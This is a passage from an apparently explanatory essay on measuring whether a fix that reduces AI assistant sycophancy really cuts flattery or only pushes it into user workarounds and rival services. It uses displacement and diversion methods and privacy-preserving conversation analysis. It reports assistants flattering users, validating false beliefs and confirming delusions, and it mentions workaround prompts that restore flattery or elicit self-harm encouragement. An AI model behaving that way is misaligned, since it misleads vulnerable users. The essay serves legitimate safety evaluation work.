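A loop also requires the assistant to flatter more when requests are slanted. The evaluator can measure this by giving the model an even-handed and a slanted version of the same request. Suppose that, before a fix, a flattering reply makes the next request 30 percentage points more likely to be slanted, and a slanted request makes flattery 50 points more likely. The product, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, corresponds to g in Li's model and is the average number of extra flattering replies that one chance flattering reply causes in the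 next exchange. If the fix lowers the assistant's reaction to 20 points, the product drops to 0.06, even though users react to flattery as before.

An average value of g can hide the users who matter most. If g were 0.8 for 2% of users and 0.045 for everyone else, the average would still be about 0.06. A flattering reply to someone in the 2% would start a run of about five such replies, including the first, but would have almost no further consequences for most users. The evaluator should therefore estimate g separately for users grouped by how they used the assistant before the fix, and repeat the estimate every few weeks. If g falls at launch and then rises again among people who have adopted a workaround, they have probably rebuilt the loop.

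## Estimating how much of the behaviour moved elsewhere

A developer can run all of these tests and still not know what happened to the people who left, because it has records only of its own service. Suppose the man who quarrelled with his sister stops asking ChatGPT about her a week after a fix. OpenAI's logs would look the same whether he had stopped asking any assistant about his family, had moved to one that takes his side, or had used two assistants all along and now took his family questions to the other one.

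Someone who already uses both ChatGPT and another assistant can move the behaviour to the other assistant without opening a new account, and may keep using ChatGPT for other things, such as recipes. Most of the evidence about using several services at once comes from businesses. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, and found that apps commonly use several models at once. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. It concludes that businesses tend to add providers rather than replace them. If individuals do the same, a count of cancelled accounts will miss much of the movement.

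A holdback group can at least show how many people left because of the fix. If 6% of people with the new model stop using the service within three months, compared with 4% of those who kept the old one, the fix probably drove away about 2% of users. The evaluator needs data from outside the service to find out where they went.

### Where the lost use goes

Economists who study mergers use the diversion ratio, which is the share of one product's lost sales that goes to another product. According to the US Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, a high ratio means that the two products compete closely. The measure doesn't require prices, and Conlon and Mortimer (2022) explain in *The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers* that it can also describe what customers do when a product gets worse or disappears. It can therefore be applied to an AI assistant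 that stops flattering its users, because the change makes the product worse for those who liked the flattery.

The diversion ratio measures use, not flattery, so an evaluator has to multiply it by the rate of the target behaviour at the new service. If L is the number of conversations lost because of the fix, Dₖ is the share that goes to service k, and rₖ is the rate of flattery these people get there, then

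flattery that moved = L × (D₁r₁ + D₂r₂ + …)

Suppose the users who left used to have 1,000 conversations a month with the assistant, and the old model flattered them in 800. They take 600 of these conversations to a service that flatters them in half, take 100 to one that flatters them in 20%, and give up the other 300. The new services flatter them in 300 + 20 = 320 conversations, so 70% of the use and 40% of the flattery moved elsewhere. If they had stayed and the new model had flattered them in 20% of conversations, they would have had 200 flattering conversations, so by this measure leaving made them worse off.

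The rate of the behaviour in a rival assistant has to come from requests like those of the users who switched to it. The rival's average over all its users could be low because most of them ask about unrelated things, such as spreadsheets.

Diversion ratios also depend on why people leave. Conlon and Mortimer show that the overall ratio can change even when each person's ratio stays the same, because different events drive away different people. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users want flattery and would take 80% of their conversations to a companion app, while everyone else would take 10% there. If everybody used the assistant equally and it shut down, the overall ratio would be about 14%. If a fix drove away a group in which 60% wanted flattery, the ratio would be 52%. An evaluator can't simply assume that a ratio measured after a price rise or during a long outage applies to a fix.

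### The displacement quotient

Criminologists face a similar problem when the police clear drug dealers from one street and the dealers may only have moved to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure they developed for this, the weighted displacement quotient:

(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the amount of crime in the treated place, B is the amount in a nearby place where that crime might move, and C is the amount in a comparison place that neither the treatment nor the displaced crime reaches. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the treatment. Dividing by C removes changes that happened everywhere.

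Suppose crime in the treated place (A) falls from 100 to 60, crime in the nearby place (B) rises from 50 to 70, and C stays at 100. The numerator is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the denominator is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the quotient is −0.5. Half of the reduction therefore moved to the nearby place. A quotient below −1 would mean the nearby place got worse by more than the treated place improved. A positive quotient means crime fell in the nearby place too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

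Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, warns that the quotient is descriptive and that its inventors meant it to detect displacement, not to measure its absolute size. In the example, −0.5 can be read as "half" because C is steady and crime can move only to B.

C is unlikely to be steady for assistants, because the whole market is growing. If C had risen from 100 to 125 while A and B changed as before, the quotient would be about −0.12. Most of the rise in B would then be ordinary growth.

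The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides to evaluating police projects, notes that the treated "area" can also be a transport system or a group of shops. To apply the quotient to a fix, an evaluator could let A be the number of flattering replies a month on the fixed service and B the number on the services where its users are most likely to go. A and B have to be total numbers of replies, because the share of flattering replies on a rival service might not change when people bring their conversations there.

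Finding a good C is harder. A rival assistant that follows the general growth of the market will probably also attract some of the people who leave. Suppose C rises from 100 to 110 only because of such people, while A and B change as in the first example. Then 30 of the 40 lost units, or 75%, have moved, but the quotient is −0.3, which greatly understates the displacement. If the developer releases a fix country by country, the same assistant in a country that doesn't have the fix yet would make a better C, as long as the evaluator measures A and B only where the fix has arrived.

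The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also gives a formula for the total net effect, which adds the change in the nearby place to the change in the treated one:

(A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

In the first example this is 40 − 20 = 20, so the fix prevented 20 units overall. If people who leave also raise C to 110, the formula gives 35, but the real net reduction is 10.

Cahill applied the quotient to public housing that the authorities were rebuilding in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., and looked for displaced crime in rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around each site. The Milwaukee results were mixed, with some signs of displacement, while in Washington the benefits seemed to spread. But the Washington authorities had moved residents all over the city, and Cahill had no record of where each one went, so she couldn't test whether crime had moved with them. Similarly, an evaluator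 who monitors two rival assistants couldn't tell whether the behaviour had moved with users who scattered across dozens of small services.

Displacement of crime is less common than one might expect. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which had looked for displacement 572 times. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they found displacement in 26% of these examinations and benefits spreading in 27%. When researchers looked for crime moving to another place, they found it in 23% of examinations and found that nearby places improved in 37%. Bowers and Johnson found that successful burglary prevention schemes were more likely to help the surrounding area than to harm it. These percentages don't measure how much of the crime moved.

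A fix to one assistant could conceivably have benefits elsewhere. Rival developers might copy it, or a user who learned to ask fairer questions might ask them of every assistant. But displacement may well be more common here than in the crime studies, because a user can open another assistant in seconds, whereas a burglar who gives up on one street has to find another suitable house.

### Reddit communities that moved to their own sites

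Two communities that left Reddit show why the amount of activity and its content need to be measured separately. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks doomed them to rejection, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Organisers from both communities set up replacement sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it, using more than 6 million posts.

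The researchers fitted a trend line to each period and measured the gap between the lines at the time of the move. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel one. These figures measure only the immediate drop, and posting grew afterwards. By the researchers' counts, the Trump site had only about 10% fewer posts and comments over its 120 days than the subreddit had, partly because activity jumped after the killing of George Floyd. The incel site had about 15% more.

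It is therefore hard to say how much the incel ban reduced posting. Before the ban, the subreddit's number of posts per day had been rising by about 20 every day. At that rate, it would have had about 720,000 posts in the next 120 days, while the new site had 411,000. Posting was 43% lower than that forecast, but no lower than in the period before the ban. An evaluator of a fix to a fast-growing assistant would also have to choose whether to compare with a forecast or with the period before the fix.

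About 18,000 users had posted on the incel subreddit, but only about 2,300 posted on the new site. To find out whether the move had made people more active, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites, and matched 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels. The matched people had been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after moving. Among the Trump supporters, posts per person fell by about 43%, and the most active quarter posted only around 25% as much as before. Some of the drop among the most active would probably have happened anyway, since people who are posting unusually often tend to post less later.

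The share of posts that software rated as toxic rose by about 32% among matched Trump supporters. It rose by 10% among matched incels, but that increase wasn't statistically significant. If someone writes 43% fewer posts and the share that are toxic rises by 32%, they write about 25% fewer toxic posts. This estimate is rough because the two averages cover somewhat different people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it isn't clear whether a smaller but more toxic community is better for society.

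The same could happen after a fix. If a few heavy users move to an app that never disagrees with them, total flattery may fall even though someone like the man with the prime numbers gets more of it in each conversation.

The drops in activity may not carry over to assistants, because a forum member who moves early finds few people to talk to, while an assistant answers as readily on a small service as on a large one. The study also followed each community to only one new site, so it missed incels who moved to another subreddit, r/Braincels, which reportedly became popular after the ban.

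### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using records of more than 8,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. This effect may be smaller than it sounds, because the chance was only 2.4% to begin with and broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

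The recovery could mean people had found a way around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted average of other EU countries that had followed similar trends before the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, which provide anonymous connections that are hard to block, rose by about 10% and stayed higher all week.

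The different timing suggests that searches measure how many people are learning a workaround rather than how many are using it. Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again. An evaluator who saw searches for "make ChatGPT nicer" decline after a fix could wrongly conclude that users had given up.

The study can't show how many people moved to another assistant. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stayed available during the ban. Some developers may therefore have recovered by switching tools, and others by working without an assistant.

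Workarounds can also make an intervention's effect look smaller than it was for the people it reached. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that the ban reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%, but could not identify which of them had bypassed it. If a third of them had bypassed it and were unaffected, productivity fell by about 13% among the rest.

The ChatGPT ban is only a partial guide to what happens after a behaviour is removed, because the ban removed a whole service and people who used a VPN went back to the same ChatGPT. They stayed in OpenAI's logs, but probably appeared to be in another country.

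### Age-verification laws

Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states, while its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) provides unusually good evidence of what users did, because its data follow the same people across sites. The data come from Comscore, a measurement company that records the browsing of about 550,000 American internet users who have agreed to it.

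Brown and colleagues compared devices in states where Pornhub had just closed with devices in states where it was still open. The table shows what had happened four to eight weeks later to the time the average device used to spend on the top 25 adult sites.

| Time on adult sites before the block | Minutes a week |
|---|---|
| On sites that ignored the law | 2.29 |
| On restricted sites, and stayed there | 1.41 |
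| On restricted sites, and moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 |
| On restricted sites, and stopped | 0.49 |

Restricted sites lost 0.98 minutes, and half of that went to other sites, a diversion ratio of 50%. If users hadn't responded at all, the restrictions would have removed 2.39 minutes. They removed only 0.49, so the offset share, which counts both workarounds and moves to other sites, was about 80%. The researchers found no meaningful move to sites outside the top 25.

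Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but total time on the top 25 sites fell by only about 10%. A developer that measures only its own service could similarly overestimate its success. The 2.29 minutes spent on sites that ignored the law also limited what the restrictions could achieve, even though no time moved to those sites. In the same way, a fix to ChatGPT can't reduce the flattery that its users already get from another assistant.

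The researchers couldn't detect VPNs directly. They inferred VPN use from continued time on blocked sites, though some visits may have reached only the page announcing the block. They also had no direct data on minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and the indirect evidence was mixed.

Data on searches give a much rougher picture. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang and colleagues used Google Trends and found that, three months after the laws passed, searches for the main restricted site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a site that ignored the law had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. The first two figures are percentages of different starting amounts, which Google Trends doesn't publish, so their similarity doesn't mean that nearly all the searches moved to the second site. Google Trends also assigns searches to states by internet address, so it can misplace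 people who use a VPN. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches stayed high for about 20 weeks, much longer than in Italy, where the ban was short.

### Data on people who use several assistants

The Comscore study is a good model for measuring movement between assistants. An evaluator with a similar panel could see a person's time on ChatGPT fall and their time on Claude rise in the same week. But Comscore records visits and their length, so its data can't distinguish an hour of flattery from an hour of help with a tax form. People who accept tracking in exchange for free software may also differ from everyone else. Desktop computers made up 87% of the devices in Brown and colleagues' sample, although most visits to pornography sites come from phones, and the panel missed private browsing. Someone confiding in an AI companion might well use a phone or a private window.

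Even a large panel may include few people who used the removed model. Suppose 30% of the 550,000 panel members used ChatGPT, and 0.1% of those users chose GPT-4o on a given day, the share OpenAI reported in January 2026. That would leave 165 people, of whom perhaps only a few dozen would have moved elsewhere.

Companies that estimate web traffic and app downloads cover many more services but publish only totals. If ChatGPT loses a million visits in a month when Claude gains a million, the people who left ChatGPT may not be the ones who joined Claude. Fradkin found that some new models mainly attract new users while others take them from competitors, so a rival's growth alone isn't evidence of migration. Website totals also leave out people who reach a model through its API. The advantage of totals is that publishing them reveals nothing about any one person.

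Evaluators can survey people about what they would use instead. When two supermarket chains wanted to merge, the UK's competition regulator asked shoppers where they would have gone that day if the store had been closed for six months. A developer could ask users of an old model a similar question before retiring it. Conlon and Mortimer prefer asking about a product disappearing to asking about a small change, because most people wouldn't react to a small change and their guesses may be unreliable. To apply the answers to a fix, the evaluator would have to give more weight to those from people the fix is likely to drive away.

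Survey answers can be biased too, because people who want a model back may exaggerate how irreplaceable it is, as with the GPT-4o posts. People can report which assistant they use, but probably not how much it flatters them, since many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook flattery for objectivity. A survey inside the app also misses people who have already left. An anonymous survey intrudes little on privacy, though some people may still not want to admit to using a companion app.

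Data donation could show which services people moved to and how the assistants there responded. Users would download their chat histories from each service and give them to researchers, who could check whether the man asked more slanted questions after he switched and whether the new assistant agreed with him more. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they may delete the chats they are ashamed of, which could be the most important ones. The histories are also very private, and they expose people who never agreed to take part, such as the man's sister, whose finances he describes in his chats. Researchers could reduce the risk by running the grading program on his own computer and collecting only the scores.

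Services that route requests to many companies' models, such as OpenRouter, can observe switching directly, because a customer's requests to different models pass through one account. Fradkin found that new models there gain users quickly and level off within weeks, which suggests that an evaluator wouldn't have to wait long to see a move. But his results are preliminary and date from April 2025, and many of the customers are apps. When an app's maker switches to a cheaper model, thousands of people may get a different assistant without choosing it. The data also excludes anyone who goes directly from ChatGPT to Claude. Publishing only totals reveals little about individual customers, but the routing service may learn a lot about what they do with every model.

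### The privacy cost of following people

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could match people across sites because the usernames were public, and they released their data without names or the text of posts. Accounts with an assistant are private, but two companies could count the customers they share by comparing scrambled lists of email addresses. They would miss people who use a different address for each account, and they would have to cooperate with a competitor.

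Even the fact that someone moved to another assistant can be sensitive. If a fix stopped an assistant from encouraging delusions, a list of people who left for a more agreeable one would hint at who was having delusions. Some of them may have left because they didn't want the developer to monitor them. The developer has no obvious right to follow former customers to another company's service, though it might argue that it needs to find these people to help them.

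An evaluator can estimate displacement without tracking each user who leaves. The holdback group shows how many conversations were lost, a panel of people who have agreed to tracking provides the diversion ratios, and tests of the rival assistants show how often they flatter users. The test prompts should resemble those of the people who left, but the evaluator should write new ones, because sending real conversations to a rival would disclose private information.

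The drawback is that the errors multiply. If 30 to 70% of lost conversations go to other assistants, and those assistants flatter the user in 30 to 60% of them, then 9 to 42 flattering conversations reappear for every 100 lost. If the number lost is also uncertain by a factor of three, the highest estimate of the total is 14 times the lowest.

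## A worked assessment of one fix

In this invented example, an assistant has 10 million conversations a month and flatters the user in 1 million of them. The heaviest users have 1 million of the total conversations and half of the flattering ones, so the assistant flatters them in half of their conversations. It flatters everyone else in 500,000 of their 9 million conversations, or 5.6%.

The developer releases a fix that cuts the rate to 2% for users who don't change how they use the assistant. If nobody changed anything, there would be 200,000 episodes a month, 800,000 fewer than before. This 80% fall is the direct effect of the fix. A fixed-prompt test also shows an 80% fall if its prompts resemble the old traffic.

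Three months later, ordinary users are using the assistant as before. Among the heaviest users, half of conversations now include a workaround that brings the flattery rate back to 50%. The other half have moved to another assistant, which also flatters them 50% of the time.

| After the fix | Conversations | Rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9,000,000 | 2% | 180,000 |
| Heaviest users, with a workaround | 500,000 | 50% | 250,000 |
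| Heaviest users, on another service | 500,000 | 50% | 250,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 6.8% | 680,000 |

The service's logs cover only the first two rows and contain 430,000 episodes, 57% fewer than before. Across both services there are 680,000 episodes, 32% fewer than before. All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 80% measures how the new model answers old requests, the 57% what happens on this service, and the 32% what people get across both services.

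Without any response from users, the fix would have left 200,000 episodes, but there are 680,000. Users have restored 480,000 of the 800,000 episodes the fix would have removed, an offset share of 60%. Workarounds and migration each account for 240,000 of the restored episodes, because each involves 500,000 conversations that would have had 10,000 episodes at the new rate and instead have 250,000.

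After the fix, episodes among ordinary users fell 64%, from 500,000 to 180,000, while episodes among the heaviest users stayed at 500,000. The developer may have made the fix for people like the man with the prime numbers, but if he is a heavy user, it has probably done nothing for him.

### Four verdicts

The developer needs a rule for turning these figures into a verdict, and should write it down before the release so that nobody can choose cut-offs to suit the results. The cut-offs here are arbitrary, but they are workable:

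- **Reduced:** episodes fell across all services, and users undid less than a quarter of the direct effect.
- **Partly offset:** episodes fell across all services, but users undid a quarter or more of the direct effect.
- **Displaced:** at least half of the fall in the service's own logs reappeared on other services. This verdict overrides the first two.
- **Undetermined:** the plausible range of the figures includes more than one of the other verdicts.

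The rule assumes that the fix had a direct effect and that the users who stayed didn't undo all of it. If either assumption is false, the developer should report that the fix failed.

In the invented case, 570,000 episodes disappeared from the logs and 250,000 of them (44%) reappeared elsewhere. With an offset share of 60%, the verdict is "partly offset". The rule is more useful when the developer applies it to each group separately. For ordinary users, the verdict is "reduced". For the heaviest users, logged episodes fell by 250,000 and all of them reappeared on the other service, so the verdict is "displaced".

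### When does the migration figure change the verdict?

The least certain number is the 250,000 episodes on the other service, because the developer's records show only that 500,000 conversations are missing. If x is the number of episodes on that service, the total is 430,000 + x and the offset share is (230,000 + x)/800,000.

| Episodes elsewhere | Change across services | Offset share | Change for the heaviest users | Verdict |
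|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −57% | 29% | −50% | Partly offset |
| 100,000 | −47% | 41% | −30% | Partly offset |
| 250,000 | −32% | 60% | none | Partly offset |
| 285,000 | −28.5% | 64% | +7% | Displaced |
| 400,000 | −17% | 79% | +30% | Displaced |
| 600,000 | +3% | 104% | +70% | Displaced |

The workarounds alone push the offset share above a quarter, so the verdict can't be "reduced", however low the migration figure is. The verdict changes to "displaced" at 285,000 episodes, which only requires the other assistant to flatter these people 57% of the time instead of 50%. For the fix to have increased flattery overall, x would have to exceed 570,000. That is more than the number of missing conversations, so people would have to talk more on the new service than they did on the old one, as they might well do on a companion app.

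Suppose the evaluator believes that 60 to 100% of the missing conversations moved, and that the other assistant flatters people in 45 to 70% of them. Then x is between 135,000 and 350,000. This range includes 285,000, so the overall verdict is "undetermined", though the developer can still say that flattery fell by 22 to 44%. The heaviest users' verdict is "displaced" throughout the range. With a lower range, such as 45,000 to 210,000, the overall verdict would be "partly offset" and the heaviest users' verdict would be "undetermined".

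### Weighting by harm

So far, praise for a mediocre poem counts as much as agreement with a delusion. An evaluator could separate them using a scale from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues had a language model grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. The model graded, among other things, each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In a mild case, the assistant is sycophantic or lets a small factual error pass. In a moderate case, it validates questionable beliefs, and in a severe case, it confirms a delusion or makes up information.

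Severe cases occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The scale measures potential harm rather than actual harm. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people often don't mention it in the same chat.

The scale ranks cases but doesn't specify how many mild ones equal a severe one, so the evaluator has to choose weights and should try several. In the invented case, suppose an episode harms a heavy user five times as much as an ordinary user. Total harm before the fix is 500,000 + 5 × 500,000 = 3 million units. After the fix, it is 180,000 + 5 × 500,000 = 2.68 million units, a fall of only 11%.

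The other service may also be more dangerous, for example because it doesn't respond properly to a crisis. If each episode there does 7.5 units of harm instead of 5, total harm after the fix is about 3.3 million units, 10% more than before, even though the number of episodes has fallen by 32%.

Users' ratings are a poor source of weights. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They rated conversations well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice in a way that didn't fit their values, but in many of those cases they had already said they regretted it.

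Weights also matter because an episode can get worse as it goes on, and the simple count treats a conversation as one episode however far it escalates. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, users most commonly asked for validation, received it and built on it, and most groups of such conversations escalated. This looks a lot like the feedback loop, but the evidence comes from a model's summaries of many chats and doesn't show that the replies caused the escalation.

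### What to record, and when

Before the release, the developer should group users by how much they use the assistant and measure the target behaviour in each group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach at OpenAI. It compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 on at least one day, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. Several weeks of activity would be a better basis for grouping users than one busy day. The developer could also group users by how long they have had an account, as Anthropic's Economic Index did in March 2026, according to PPC Land.

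The developer also needs to measure a behaviour that the fix shouldn't affect, such as how often the assistant gets arithmetic wrong. If measured arithmetic errors fall by a third in the same month that flattery falls, the grading program or the mix of conversations may have changed. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that the potential for distortion in user-rated conversations rose after May 2025, about when Anthropic released new Claude models. They couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the willingness to confide had changed.

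The record should include the release date, the dates of all later measurements, and any other planned change that could affect the results, such as a new tone control or a price rise. Setting the dates in advance stops the developer from reporting whichever month looks best. The developer should also write down the cut-offs and harm weights, choose the holdback group, and save a sample of prompts for replay. Saving the prompts can't wait, because services delete old chats. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations for their historical analysis because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

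In the first weeks, the developer should record each group's rate of flattery, new or changed standing instructions, repeated requests across chats, and conversations lost relative to the holdback group. It should also record its own concessions, such as making the model warmer. These figures show how users are responding, but it is too early for a verdict. Suppose that after one month only a fifth of the heaviest users' conversations have changed, half through workarounds and half through migration. The total across services is then 296,000 episodes and the offset share is 12%, so the rule gives "reduced". Two months later, the same rule gives "partly offset".

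Months later, the developer should repeat the measurements for the original groups, including people who now rarely use the service, and replay the new prompts on both models. By then an outside panel may have enough data to estimate x. If users have agreed to let the developer keep their baseline conversations, it should also regrade some of them to check that the grader hasn't become more lenient.

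### Counting episodes without reading conversations

A developer can do much of this without having staff read private chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and software groups similar conversations. Claude then summarises each group without private details. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, the system reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

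Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Its groups are a poor way to count flattery, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends asking a fixed multiple-choice question about every conversation and counting the answers. The question needs a "none" option, because a model that has to choose a problem will choose one even for an ordinary chat.

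A random sample of 100,000 conversations would measure a 2% rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, so grading errors matter more than sample size. Suppose the true rate falls from 10% to 2%, a fall of 80%. If the grader catches every flattering conversation but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, the measured rate falls from 10.9% to 3.0%, a fall of only 73%.

| Quantity in the invented case | Can such a system supply it? |
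|---|---|
| 1 million episodes before the fix | Yes, with a sample and a fixed question |
| Half of them among the heaviest users | Only if each answer stays linked to the user's group |
| 2% for people who change nothing | No, this takes a replay, though the same grader can judge the replies |
| 250,000 episodes with workarounds | Partly, since it may not have access to standing instructions |
| 500,000 missing conversations | No, this takes account records and a holdback group |
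| 250,000 episodes elsewhere | No |

Phang and colleagues show that what the second row describes is possible. They attached automatic labels to internal user identifiers and stored the labels but not the conversations. But each study in Anthropic's research programme draws a new sample, so nobody can follow the same people from before a fix to after it.

Anthropic has already used its system to study flattery. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for advice about their own lives and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on artificial scenarios based on these patterns. It tested models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship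 advice was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this difference came from the new training, or whether users responded by pushing back harder.

The sample contained only one conversation per user. This is sensible for describing what people ask about, but it would miss much of the problem in the invented case. If the heaviest users are 1% of all users, the original rate measured from such a sample would be 6% instead of 10%.

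Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that an attacker who plants conversations can make a system like Clio leak information about other people's conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack very difficult in practice, and outside testers who had two weeks with its published data couldn't identify any users.

Google's alternative, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Urania*, has a formal guarantee called differential privacy. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible outputs, the system M satisfies

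Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the published results look almost the same whether or not a particular conversation was in the data. The system does this partly by adding random noise to each group's size and dropping groups that seem too small. With ε = 1, the noise usually changes a single count by only a conversation or two, which hardly matters for 250,000 episodes. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes how Google has since applied the method to requests for its image generator, Nano Banana.

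The privacy guarantee covers each conversation, not each person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that protecting people who have many conversations would require controlling how much each person contributes. Suppose the heaviest users have 100 conversations a month each and account for half of the measured episodes. If the system counts at most 20 conversations per person and ordinary users stay below that limit, the heaviest users' share drops to a sixth. The evaluator would have to correct for this to avoid underestimating the share of the group whose data determines the verdict.

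Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research teams ran their own studies on Claude data. One of them, the AI evaluation organisation METR, got a sample from before and after a model release, which a study of a fix needs. But Anthropic, understandably, withheld descriptions of how users got round its safeguards. The affected groups were under 5% of each dataset, but an independent evaluator would need some of that information to count workarounds.

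The rate in the last row of the table has to come from outside the developer's own system. Sharma and colleagues published their grading prompts so that others can apply them to different assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) takes a similar approach with chat histories donated by people in four countries, sorting them into the companies' own categories so the results can be compared directly. The same method could provide the missing rate if people who had switched assistants donated their histories.

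### Driving users out of view

After a fix, a developer may want to penalise the workarounds it can see, and it already has the tools to do so. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety enforcement, it leaves out some of the privacy protections and can link results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found many accounts using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and that Anthropic removed them after staff investigated. Such a system could similarly flag people who share a prompt that restores flattery, although asking for flattery is not abuse.

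Suppose the developer in the invented case suspends accounts that use workarounds. Four-fifths of those 500,000 conversations move to the other service, and the rest continue at the new default rate. The developer's logs now show only 182,000 episodes, a fall of 82%, but the total across services is 632,000, a fall of 37%. That total fall is slightly better than the 32% before the suspensions, but 71% of the remaining episodes are now on a service the developer can't observe, up from 37%.

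If the other assistant flatters these people 70% of the time instead of 50%, the suspensions make things worse, because flattery across services falls by 19% with them and would have fallen by 22% without them. The developer's logs are the same whether the other assistant's rate is 50% or 70%.

Monitoring may drive people away even without penalties. Tamkin and colleagues warn that some users could find a system like Clio invasive, though they did not measure this. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 27% of respondents had used ChatGPT for mental health support, even though respondents had clear reservations about privacy. Their views on sharing chatbot data depended mostly on conditions such as consent and anonymity. They might therefore accept an anonymous count of flattering replies but object to one that could lead to a suspension. Keeping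 these two kinds of count separate takes some care, since Anthropic passes total policy violations from its research runs to its safety team.

There is still a case for acting against some workarounds. If a prompt reliably gets the assistant to encourage self-harm, leaving it alone to keep the statistics complete would be indefensible, and some users will give up when it stops working. But the developer can block the reply without suspending the account. About one in 300 of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied showed signs of severe vulnerability, and a person in that state is probably safer on a service that can recognise a crisis than on one that advertises that it will agree with its users.
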